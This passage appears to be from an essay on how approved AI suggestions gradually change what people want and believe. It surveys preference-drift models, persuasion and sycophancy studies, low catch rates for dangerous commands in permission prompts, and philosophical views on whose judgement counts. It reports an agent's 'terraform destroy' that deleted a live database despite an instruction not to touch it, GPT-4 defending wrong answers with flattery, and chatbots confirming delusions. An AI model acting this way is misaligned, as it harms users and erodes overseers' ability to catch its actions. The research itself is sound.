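The psychologist Amos Tversky produced longer circles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). The safest of his five gambles gave an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each of the others added 25 cents to the prize and took 1 in 24 off the chance of winning, ending with a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Tversky selected participants who seemed prone to such patterns. Several of them tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, which had almost the same odds, but the better odds when comparing the safest gamble with the riskiest. These preferences have the same structure as the self-torturer's bargain. Four swaps,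 each of which looks like a small improvement, would take such a person from average winnings of $1.83 to $1.46, and she would then want to go back.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober questioned this evidence in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They reconsidered data from Tversky and more than twenty other studies, and showed that many of the results could come from people whose ranking is consistent at any given moment but changes over time. Suppose a woman ranks three restaurants ABC on a third of her days, BCA on another third and CAB on the rest. Over many days, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices look circular even though her ranking is consistent every day.

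If they are right, there is little firm evidence that many people have stable circular preferences, and the two-of-three rule is better treated as an illustration than as a description of how people choose. But a person whose ranking changes from day to day could still approve a series of swaps that leaves her worse off. An assistant could propose each swap on a day when she favored it, leading her around the same circle and charging her each time.

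### When the suggestions change the person

The suggestions themselves may alter what the person wants, and changing moods are a mild case of this. Suppose the daughter's taste in dinners is a compass bearing, with a quiet family meal due north and a banquet due south. She approves any suggestion within 30 degrees of her current bearing, and each one she accepts turns her 10 degrees towards it. If every suggestion is 30 degrees clockwise from her current bearing, she faces south after 18 of them, although at the start she would have refused anything more than 30 degrees from north.

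Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a more careful model of the same kind. They represent a person's preferences and each recommended item, such as a film, as arrows of length 1, here written $p$ and $q$. After seeing an item, the person's preferences change according to the rule

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t$$

and the new arrow is then rescaled to length 1. The term $p_t^\top q_t$ is the cosine of the angle between the arrows and measures how much the person likes the item. Liked items pull her preferences towards them and disliked items push them away. The number $\eta$ measures how easily she changes. If it is about 0.59, an item 30 degrees away moves her 10 degrees, as in the compass example.

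Under this rule, being more selective delays the daughter's turn to the south but doesn't prevent it. If she approved only suggestions within 10 degrees of her current taste, each would turn her by about 3.7 degrees, and she would face south after 50 suggestions instead of 18.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that if an assistant keeps repeating one suggestion, her preferences move towards that item and stay between it and where she began. To reverse her preferences, the assistant has to keep finding new suggestions, each a little further from where she began. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) proves a related result about a simple learning program that keeps a table of how good each action seems after each possible recommendation. Adding possible recommendations never shrinks the set of states the recommender can bring about. With enough of them, and enough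 variety in the table, the recommender can get the program to take any action. The same reasoning applies to some extent to people, even though they don't choose from a table, because each extra suggestion or wording is another chance to find one that works.

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, ratings can also rise because a person's taste has changed. Suppose someone's taste in music lies midway between jazz and folk, 30 degrees from each, and $\eta$ is 1. The service plays her only jazz. After three plays, her taste is about 4 degrees from jazz, and her rating for it has risen from 0.87 to more than 0.99. The service measures this as an improvement, but it comes entirely from the change in her taste. Dean and Morgenstern prove that playing almost any item she likes at all would earn about the same ratings in the long run, so the goal of high ratings provides no strong incentive to preserve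 her original taste.

They propose rewarding the service for leaving her preferences unchanged. Recommending the item closest to her original taste doesn't achieve this, because her preferences drift towards that item. A random mixture can work better, such as jazz half the time and folk the other half. If the items are varied enough and she becomes less impressionable over time, the designer can choose a mixture that very probably keeps her preferences close to where they started. But the designer can also use this method to move her preferences to a different point, if it isn't too far from the start.

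### Drift without a destination

The rule in Dean and Morgenstern's paper comes from *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which used it to model political and commercial campaigns. In that model, a campaigner who wants to win over as many people as possible should not always promote the final position directly, because this drives away anyone who dislikes it. The best strategy is to gather a large group around some other position first, then move them gradually to the intended one. Hązła and colleagues think much real persuasion works like this, by arguing that a new thing is good because it resembles something the listener already likes.

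They also show that when nobody is campaigning and everyone hears the same series of random messages, any two people's opinions end up either the same or exactly opposite. The angle between the two opinions stays the same on average from one message to the next, so the starting angle determines the odds. Two people who start 30 degrees apart have a one in six chance of ending up opposed, and two who start at right angles have a one in two chance. Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025), in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, prove a similar split for people who influence one another, however many topics they have opinions about.

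Chance has a very different effect in these models than in Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel's, where random proposals bring a committee back to the centre. Suppose an assistant with no aim places each suggestion to the daughter's left or right at random. It would turn her from north to south in 18 suggestions only about once in 131,000 attempts. But nothing in the model pulls her back towards north, so after 300 suggestions her bearing would have almost no connection with her original one.

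Agreement can have a similar effect on beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates her beliefs perfectly but doesn't know that her chatbot is sycophantic. In each round she expresses a view, and the chatbot may pick the reply that most strengthens it. She can become almost certain of something false even though the chatbot isn't set up to promote any particular view.

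In a simplified version of the model, the user expresses each of two views with probability equal to her confidence in it, and every reply doubles the odds of the view she has just expressed. If she starts out undecided, she ends up convinced of the false view half the time, compared with about 4% of the time if she starts out 80% confident in the true one. Her initial confidence protects her, although the chatbot does nothing to help. She also never checks her beliefs against anything except the chatbot, so the model is most relevant to questions that have no easy test.

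### What would keep a person in place

People may become harder to influence with each suggestion they accept. In the compass example, suppose the second suggestion turns the daughter half as far as the first, the third a third as far, and so on. She could still end up facing south, but it would take about 37 million suggestions. If each suggestion turned her 10% less than the one before, she would never turn more than 100 degrees.

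A recommender can also fail by pushing too hard. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) models people who average their opinions with those of their contacts and are influenced less by recommendations further from their current views. If a recommender sends everyone the same moderately different position, the network has only one possible consensus. Beyond a critical point, a more extreme recommendation creates another stable consensus, further from the recommended position, where the network can get stuck. An assistant trying to move people a long way would probably do better to start with modest suggestions, though it would have to follow their opinions closely to know when to go further.

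Another possibility is that people return to what they deeply believe. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) models each user as having fixed inner beliefs that pull on their current opinions. If the recommendations stop, opinions settle at a stable balance between these beliefs and the influence of other people.

Such a pull would greatly reduce what the assistant in the compass example could do. Suppose each suggestion turns the daughter 10 degrees, and she goes back a fifth of the way towards north before the next one. She never gets further than 50 degrees from north just after a suggestion, or 40 degrees after turning back. A banquet is then outside the set of outcomes she can reach, even if the assistant is trying to lead her there.

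Whether real people have such an anchor depends partly on which preferences are involved. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. The deeper layers tend to last longer, so they could act as anchors for the others. But Kanwal and Tran think all the layers change over time. If the daughter's anchor moves a twentieth of the way towards her current bearing after each suggestion, the 40-degree limit disappears, and she faces south after a little over 90 suggestions.

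## How AI suggestions change people, and what people approve in practice

The compass example used invented figures for how far each suggestion turns the daughter and how far she turns back before the next one. Experiments with people who write or talk with AI systems give some idea of the real figures, although most follow each person for only one session. The example also assumed that she considers every suggestion before accepting it, but records of AI use suggest that many users don't.

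### Writing with a biased assistant

Autocomplete resembles approving an AI's suggestions one by one, because the software offers a few words at a time and the writer either accepts them or types something else. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Participants then answered a survey about their own views, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts and the writers' survey answers.

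The survey is better evidence of a change in opinion than the posts are, because participants reported their own views in it, while a writer in a hurry may accept a suggested sentence without quite believing it. According to AIhub (2023), most participants hadn't noticed the bias, and the team found the same effect with a second topic. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, explained that writing with the assistant doesn't feel like being persuaded because it feels like expressing your own thoughts with some help.

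Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work with two experiments on 2,582 participants, published in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). People wrote about social issues while an assistant offered biased completions, and in a survey afterwards their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says this surprised her because both methods had protected people against misinformation in earlier research.

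According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-written arguments did. The researchers explain that people who accept the suggestions are in effect writing the biased views themselves, and that writing something can change what a person believes. This is some evidence that taking in a case piece by piece changes people more than reading it whole. But writers may also spend longer thinking about a subject than readers do, which could produce the same difference.

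In these experiments, people saw many suggestions but answered the survey as soon as they finished writing. So the experiments show that the person's half of the state, $h$ in the earlier model, can change during one task, but not whether a hundred tasks would change it further or whether it changes back overnight. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues were still investigating how long the effect lasts.

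### How much of a shift lasts

Researchers have followed people for longer after conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them.

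The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than a neutral chat did. Ordinary people recruited online moved them 4.7 points further and elite debaters 8.3, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

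The AI systems' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

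This resembles Wei Dai's worry about an honest AI with a slight bias. But Dai's AI was trying to help, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues instructed theirs to persuade, so their experiments are better evidence about what steering can do than about drift.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked the same people for their views again. Among the 2,782 who answered, the effect of the AI systems had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, people who had talked with an AI system gave Save the Children about 21p more of a £1 bonus than people who had a neutral chat. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect.

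So most of a single push wears off, as it does in the models where something pulls the daughter back towards north. What happens after repeated pushes depends on how the effect fades, and one follow-up can't reveal that. Suppose a woman has a conversation like this about the same issue every month, always arguing for the same side. Let $x_n$ be how far she is from her original view just after the $n$th conversation, and suppose each shift fades steadily:

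$$x_{n+1} = k\,x_n + 12.9$$

If $k$ is about 0.83, a shift of 12.9 points shrinks to 1.9 in ten months, as it did in the follow-up. The shifts then add up, and after the sixth conversation she is about 51 points from where she started. But if each shift falls to 1.9 points within days and stays there, she is only about 22 points away. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume the sixth conversation shifts her as much as the first. They would also be much lower if the AI argued for the other side in some of the conversations.

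Nobody in the experiments had a monthly series like this. Many people took part in several sessions, but each session within an experiment was about a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues say that future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects, and note that 14 minutes of steady attention is hard to get from people who aren't paid for it. An assistant that someone uses for work every day might get it more easily than a political campaign would.

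An assistant that someone has used for months could also tailor its arguments to them, but the evidence that tailoring makes arguments more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive with large-scale experiments in which personalisation had only small effects. Larger models aren't always more persuasive either. Bocconi University describes a study in which fairly small open-source models could rival both the leading models and human writers. However, the study didn't test tailored arguments or arguments spread over a conversation, either of which might give larger models an advantage.

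### Bias that feeds back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes closer to studying repetition. In experiments with 1,401 participants, AI systems tended to amplify biases in human judgements, and people who interacted with these systems became more biased themselves. This effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with each other, partly because of how people perceive AI. Participants often didn't notice this effect.

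A loop like this can start from a small bias. Suppose teachers pass 53% of borderline essays when they should pass half. An AI system that learns from their marks passes 60%, and teachers who see its verdicts start to pass 56%. If the next system learns from those teachers, it learns from marks that are more biased than the ones the first system learned from.

This can happen without anyone's values changing. The teachers want to pass the same essays as before, but they misjudge more of them, always in the same direction. As with the trades in the savings account, errors in one direction do far more damage than errors that cancel out. Glickman and Sharot's experiments make one-sided errors more plausible among people who rely on the same AI system, but don't show how large the bias would become over months of ordinary work.

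Questioning the AI seems an obvious protection against such errors, and Christiano's test for manipulation relies on it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. They sent 4,339 prompts, about 60 each, and many of these asked the model to explain or justify its answers.

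GPT-4 first responded with more statistics to support its original recommendation. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them that it was being open, but didn't change the recommendation. If they still weren't satisfied, it appealed more broadly to its credibility, its logic and its good relationship with the user. One of the researchers, Steven Randazzo, worries that people eventually accept the answer because the model has persuaded them or worn them down.

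An analyst who is right would also produce more evidence when challenged, so this behaviour is a fault only when the answer is wrong. Walsh reports that GPT-4 defended wrong answers too, but doesn't say how many consultants gave in. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives a different number of consultants, 244, perhaps because it includes people who never challenged the model. The consultants challenged the model repeatedly, but within a single task. After a year of such tasks, they might have learned to ignore the flattery or stopped asking questions.

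### Whether people read what they approve

People can also stop judging suggestions without changing their views. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, which suggests this but doesn't prove it. If 3% of the commands deserve to be refused, a user who reads every one carefully will also approve 97%.

A better test includes a command that people ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Once per session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

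The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have approved commands more readily than people with something at stake. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. But its figures on users' settings suggest that many people don't want to review each command. In mid-2026, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

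An overseer who catches 5% of dangerous commands would have to see 14 of them to have an even chance of stopping at least one. That catch rate gives some protection against a series with many harmful steps, but almost none against a series with one harmful step among hundreds of safe ones.

Approving commands without reading them can still be sensible. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly. The user would have to read for nearly 28 hours to catch each dangerous command. If they have good backups and the damage would take an afternoon to repair, they are better off not reading. Anthropic says that most approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

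This reasoning depends on how bad the worst commands are, and some do serious damage. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those in which users had approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting records from a live database. The rate across all sessions is presumably much lower, because the system flags suspicious ones.

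### Watching the work instead of each step

Users who stop approving every action may still supervise the work in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to more than 40% among the most experienced users. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for beginners. (A turn is one stretch of work in response to a message from the user.)

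This is evidence against the idea that people simply become careless. A user who watches the work and steps in when it goes wrong is at least considering where it is heading, which approving a single command doesn't require. This pattern also fits the finding that users reject far more plans than commands. Experienced users may have learned that their attention is more useful at some points than at others.

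The Decoder interprets the same study less favourably, noting that experienced users give the AI much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The figures support both interpretations, since the rate of interruptions nearly doubled but even experienced users let more than nine in ten turns finish uninterrupted. Anthropic doesn't attribute all of the rise in automatic approval to growing trust. Claude Code asks for approval by default, it notes, so some users may just be adjusting the settings to their preferences as they get to know the product (reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026).

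Interrupting also works only if the user notices the problem in time. Interrupting after a deletion has finished, for example, doesn't undo it. The AI's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months, which gives the user more to follow.

### A deleted database

Alexey Grigorev, an experienced user, interrupted Claude Code but still let the worst command through. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service. He described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

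Grigorev used Terraform, a program that builds servers and databases from a written description and records what it has built in a state file. His courses already ran on a system built this way, and he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month by adding the new website to it. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

When Claude ran Terraform, Grigorev noticed that it was creating many things that already existed. He stopped it and asked Claude why. The state file turned out to be on his old computer, and without it Terraform had started to build everything from scratch. He told Claude to work out which items were duplicates and delete only those. This seemed to go well, and meanwhile he copied the old Terraform files to his new computer.

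Claude unpacked those files, which replaced the new state file with the one for the live course system. Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then said it would finish removing the duplicates with `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything in the state file. It reasoned that this would be cleaner and simpler, since Terraform had created the duplicates. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let the command run.

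The command deleted the whole course system, including a database with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The automatic backups disappeared with it. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) reported the case as one of a growing number of errors in AI-assisted programming.

In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database*, an interview about the incident, Grigorev explains that he was using the mode that skips permission prompts, so he never clicked a button to approve the command. He approved it by seeing the suggestion, thinking it made sense and not stopping it. He also says he had told Claude not to touch the live system and to show him a list before deleting anything. He doesn't blame Claude, because he thinks his own way of working made the mistake possible.

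Unlike in the banquet case, Grigorev's preferences never changed. He would have rejected the outcome at any point, so it doesn't matter which standpoint he is judged from. He was mistaken about what the last step would do. Before Claude unpacked the old files, `terraform destroy` would probably have removed only the duplicates. Afterwards, the same command would destroy far more, but he was still judging it by the earlier situation.

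If Grigorev had accepted Claude's first suggestion and kept the projects separate, the command would probably not have reached his courses, so accepting too many suggestions doesn't fully explain what happened. He does say that he relied too heavily on the AI system to run Terraform. He had just watched it delete duplicates without apparent trouble, which may have made the last suggestion seem safer, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

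### Approval and regret in personal conversations

People also approve an AI's suggestions when they send a message it wrote for them or give its answer a thumbs up. In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, to adopt the AI's moral judgements instead of their own, or to act against their own values. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a conversation rarely shows what the user values or what they do afterwards.

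Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might confirm a delusion or present invented information as fact, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Programmers' experiences may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when people ask an AI about their private lives.

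One group of conversations closely resembles a series of approved steps. Users asked Claude what to write to someone they were romantically interested in, sent its answer with little or no change, and came back for the next message, continuing for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis, and sometimes told the user how many hours to wait before replying.

Such series didn't usually escalate. Users who handed over decisions and actions most often kept asking for the same sort of help, although a substantial number handed over more as the conversation went on. But most conversations that could distort a user's beliefs did escalate. A user would describe a suspicion, Claude would confirm it, and the user would build a larger theory on the confirmation. The model of the sycophantic chatbot predicts much the same spiral.

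In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average, which matters if developers train models on such ratings. Users might have liked a more careful answer just as much, but they had none to compare. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others, but increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it.

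Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, usually to partners, former partners or relatives. They approved the messages by sending them, but many immediately regretted and disavowed them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values also received far fewer thumbs up than average.

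By contrast, most people who had come to believe something false expressed continued belief instead of regret, even though some had ended relationships or lost money because of it. They also rated these conversations above average. Like Alice with her bad diet, they had no complaint. Counting regrets will therefore miss the people whose beliefs have changed most thoroughly, whether or not the change was legitimate.

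Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. However, an AI model classified the conversations and was sometimes wrong, though in tests more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

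Sharma and colleagues expect the effects to compound when they are repeated. For example, someone who ends a friendship because of a false belief has one fewer friend who could correct them. But the study looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow a person from one to the next. Among the rated conversations, potentially harmful ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase might be due to changes in Claude, changes in who left ratings, or users becoming more comfortable confiding in an AI.

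## Whose judgement decides that an outcome is disavowed

If disavowing an outcome means regretting it afterwards, the users who regretted sending Claude's messages count, but most of those who adopted false beliefs don't. If it means they would have rejected the outcome beforehand, most of those who adopted false beliefs probably count as well.

### Four endings for Alice

In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice wanted to eat better but ends up eating badly without guilt. Suppose that approved steps could also lead to three other endings:

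| Ending | Before the steps | Afterwards | On ideal reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| She eats well and comes to enjoy it | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| She eats badly and feels guilty | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| She eats badly and is content, because the assistant soothed her worries | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| She goes back to her old diet, because new tests show that she is healthy | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

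The disavowed set $D$ contains three of the four endings if the original Alice decides, one if the later Alice decides, and two if Alice decides after ideal reflection. The last column is a guess, and someone who thinks contentment is what matters would fill it in differently.

The original Alice rejects the old diet only because she doesn't know about the tests, so telling her about them would probably resolve that disagreement. No amount of information would resolve the disagreement about soothing, since both Alices could know exactly what the assistant did and still judge it differently.

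An assistant that could make people content with anything would leave $D$ empty from the later standpoint, whatever it had done to them. But the later standpoint isn't always more lenient. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate being one. At the start he rejects only the ending in which he never becomes a poet. Afterwards he rejects whichever ending he has reached, because he would be miserable as a poet and would presumably still wish he had become one if he had never tried.

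### Why the earlier self shouldn't have a veto

A rule that lets the earlier self decide everything counts a change of mind as harm even when it comes from learning. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. If developers train the chatbot to satisfy the preferences he arrived with, it will encourage those ways of thinking, even if he would soon have questioned them. Similarly, if Derek's assistant serves only his original ambition, it will keep him writing poetry indefinitely, though he scores every round of that life at −10.

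The earlier self may also be the misled one. Suppose the assistant learns what Bob wants when he already believes in conspiracy theories. It will keep showing them to him, and if he stops believing them, it will try to convert him back. Asking him again every month may not help, because he will ask for more as long as he still believes them.

Societies have changed their minds about right and wrong. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that people still living can remember when black passengers had to sit at the back of the bus, and wonders which present practices will look as bad to later generations. If voters in an earlier century could have vetoed every outcome that shocked them, they would have blocked much of what people now regard as progress.

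The earlier self has a better claim to decide if it foresaw the change. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said later, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food was similar. It is a good reason to ignore her when she asks for a burger at midnight, but a weaker one when she comes back from the doctor with good news, since she wasn't thinking of that when she gave the instruction.

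### Why the later self shouldn't decide alone

The later self has more experience, but some of its preferences may come from having had no alternative. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such adaptive preferences in 1983, using the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's taste changes without his noticing, and the change spares him frustration. Elster contrasts this with deliberate changes of character, such as when someone sets out to want less.

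One way to tell sour grapes from learning is to restore the lost option. A programmer who let an AI assistant write her code until she no longer understood it may say she never cared much about understanding it. If she spends a month relearning the code and is then dismayed at how long she went without understanding it, her indifference was probably sour grapes. If she doesn't mind and hands the work back to the assistant, she may have learned something about what matters to her.

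Not every adaptation is a mistake. A singer who loses her voice may come to love teaching, and few people would call that love false. Donald Bruckner, who defended adaptive preferences in 2009, proposed judging whether they are good or bad by whether the person endorses them. But contented Alice endorses hers, so this test can't settle her case unless endorsement must meet some further condition.

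A person's later approval may come from the process it is supposed to judge. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, notes that if someone brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips, he could easily come to regard the brainwashing as seeing the light. Approval of this kind is very weak evidence that a change was good. Suppose that 95% of people whom an assistant has changed for the better approve afterwards, and so do 90% of those whom it has changed for the worse. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a particular change was good should be only about 51% confident after hearing that the person approves.

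There is still a case for the later Alice's judgement, because she is the one who has to live her life. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist argues that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it had you never led it. If he is right, the original Alice's horror doesn't make the later Alice's life any worse. But his claim is only about how well her life goes, so it doesn't follow that the assistant was entitled to make her easier to please.

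### Judgement under better conditions

If neither version of Alice can be trusted completely, perhaps a better-placed version of her should decide. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what "better-placed" might mean.

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt wrote about the desires people have about their own desires. He compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates it and wishes it didn't move him to act, while the other is glad to have it. When the unwilling addict takes the drug, he is in a sense acting against himself, because he sides with his wish to stop. By this standard, a person endorses an outcome if she wants to have the desires it satisfies.

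The test explains what is wrong with midnight burgers, since the original Alice wants not to want them. It doesn't help with the soothed Alice, who wants fast food and is at peace with wanting it. An influence passes the test if it changes both what a person wants and what they want to want. Carlsmith also asks why a desire about desires should take priority over an ordinary desire when the two conflict, since both are only desires.

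John Rawls, also in 1971, described a method of reflection in which neither general principles nor judgements about particular cases automatically take priority. A person starts with some of each and adjusts them to fit together. Someone who believes that people should always keep promises may also be sure that it is right to miss a lunch he promised to attend to take an injured stranger to hospital. He then has to revise the principle or give up the judgement. When nothing is left to revise, he has reached what Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Where he ends up may depend on how readily he gives up a principle to save a judgement, and two careful people could differ in this.

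Under Peter Railton's ideal-adviser theory (1986), what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want for them if that version were about to be in their position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, so milk would make him worse, and he needs clear fluids. The fully informed and rational Lonnie would know this and would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

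Lonnie's adviser needs only some medical facts, but someone choosing between whole ways of life would need an adviser who knew what living each one is like. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no adviser could know this for every life, because what some lives are like depends on not knowing about the others. One of his examples is an Amish person who doesn't know what else society offers. An adviser who has lived in Paris can't experience that life as the Amish person does.

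The adviser might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. It would then remember being a farmer who loved the quiet and a surgeon who would have found the farm unbearable, and would need some further standard to decide between them. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a similar difficulty about ordinary choices, such as whether to lead a religious or a secular life. Each choice would make us a different person, who would come to value some of the things in that life.

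Sobel's objection is stronger against a complete ranking of lives than against a list of disavowed outcomes. An adviser who can't compare the farmer's life with the surgeon's may still know that both would hate to be the dinner guest holding a microphone with nothing to say. The objection matters most in cases like Alice's, where each of the two lives in dispute would give her a different attitude to the dispute.

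### Extrapolating a whole species

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out this kind of better-informed wish and act on it. In his simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Although Fred's decision is box A, Yudkowsky calls box B his volition, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to humankind. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act on these predictions only where they converge and people's wishes largely agree. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point, which could be replaced if humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured something else.

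He names three ways in which a prediction can go wrong. Spread means that the person could end up wanting any of several things, so the prediction is partly a matter of chance. Muddle means that the person's wishes contradict each other, as Derek's do. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. Accepting her old diet after the all-clear is a short distance from what Alice wants now, because she would agree as soon as someone showed her the results. A wish that she couldn't understand even after years of study would be very distant.

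In Yudkowsky's first version, distance and spread weakened "do this" much more than "don't do this". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's far-future selves would care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. This may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Before publishing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that such rules shouldn't be fixed at the start, because they could make it too hard for people to agree on better ones. The asymmetry is still useful for judging approved steps, because it lets an AI take a predicted objection seriously without claiming to know what the person ought to have instead.

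The proposal would cover the banquet if the daughter's dismay was predictable, because Yudkowsky wants the rules to change now if people would predictably object later. But it also lets an AI overrule what somebody says today because of what they would say under other conditions, which is the kind of power that approval is meant to withhold. Yudkowsky sees this danger between people. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should leave it there, because humans are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI, which would have to predict people far better than their friends can. Until an AI can do that, his advice to the friend seems to apply to it as well.

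### When the better selves disagree

Yudkowsky left open whether different ways of defining volition would lead to the same result. Carlsmith argues that they might not, and that a person may have no single idealised self to consult.

He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or obvious errors of logic. He thinks of himself as an altruist, but learns that the novel would convert him too, and that he would then think it had shown him a better way to live. A fully informed version of him would have read it, so full information seems to favour egoism, unless the novel is a sort of brainwashing. He can't settle whether it is by checking facts, because on the view he is examining there are no independent facts about value.

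Reading order may matter as well. Suppose the novel would teach a reader to distrust sentimental appeals, and an aid worker's memoir would teach her to distrust clever excuses for selfishness. She would then dismiss whichever book she read second, so the two orders would leave her with the same information but opposite values. Ten such books can be read in more than 3.6 million orders, and nothing guarantees that they would all lead her to the same values.

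A version of Carlsmith that knew everything would also be very unlike him. He calls it galaxy Joe because it might need a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something he has no concept for, and it tells him that making happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. He can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has gone badly wrong.

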